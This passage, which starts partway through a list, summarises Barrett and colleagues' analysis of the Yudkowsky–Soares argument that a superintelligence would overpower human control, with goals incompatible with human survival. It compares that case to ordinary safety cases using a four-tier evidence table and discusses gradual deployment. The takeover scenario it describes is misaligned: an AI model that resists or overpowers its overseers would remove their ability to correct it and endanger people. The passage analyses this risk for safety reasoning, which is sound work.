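- Current techniques can produce a superintelligence.
- Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
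- It would overpower human attempts to control it.
- The first fatal failure would be final.

The argument works only if all four parts are true. Adler divided the same book into three claims, which cover the second and third parts in more detail. The first and fourth parts make explicit that the argument also depends on how AI develops and on whether people would get another chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument to support an international treaty against building superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that this requires two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe, and that countries need to act now. They add that the book defends these claims far less fully than the argument itself, and that it leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable systems, for example through human malice.

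To compare this argument with ordinary safety cases, they divide systems into four groups according to what anyone can observe and test.

| System | What the evidence comes from | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and people can test it directly | The system itself | The answer |
| Exists, but people cannot test it fully | Tests of the system, and experience with similar ones | Part of the answer |
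| Does not exist yet, but belongs to a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent |
| Has no precedent | Analogies, history and general theory | The quality of the reasoning |

They place RobotCorp's system in the third group and superintelligence in the fourth. In the fourth group, the whole argument has to rest on simplifying assumptions. One such assumption is that AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power and data. This has been true enough so far, but nobody knows whether it will stay true up to superintelligence.

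The team suspected that nobody could answer all the serious defeaters to the book's argument well enough to account fully for the remaining doubt. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and an argument that superintelligence would be safe would face the same difficulty, because it too would concern a system with no precedent. The team added that even the concepts people use to think about safety may be inadequate for a superintelligence, and that recognising that people can't understand such a system may help those deciding whether to build one.

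For systems in the last two groups, Barrett and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment, so that people can eventually test claims they can now only argue about. Christiano hopes for something similar from experiments on weaker systems. But if people could not recover from the first fatal failure, gradual deployment helps only when the important failures appear first in systems that people can still correct.
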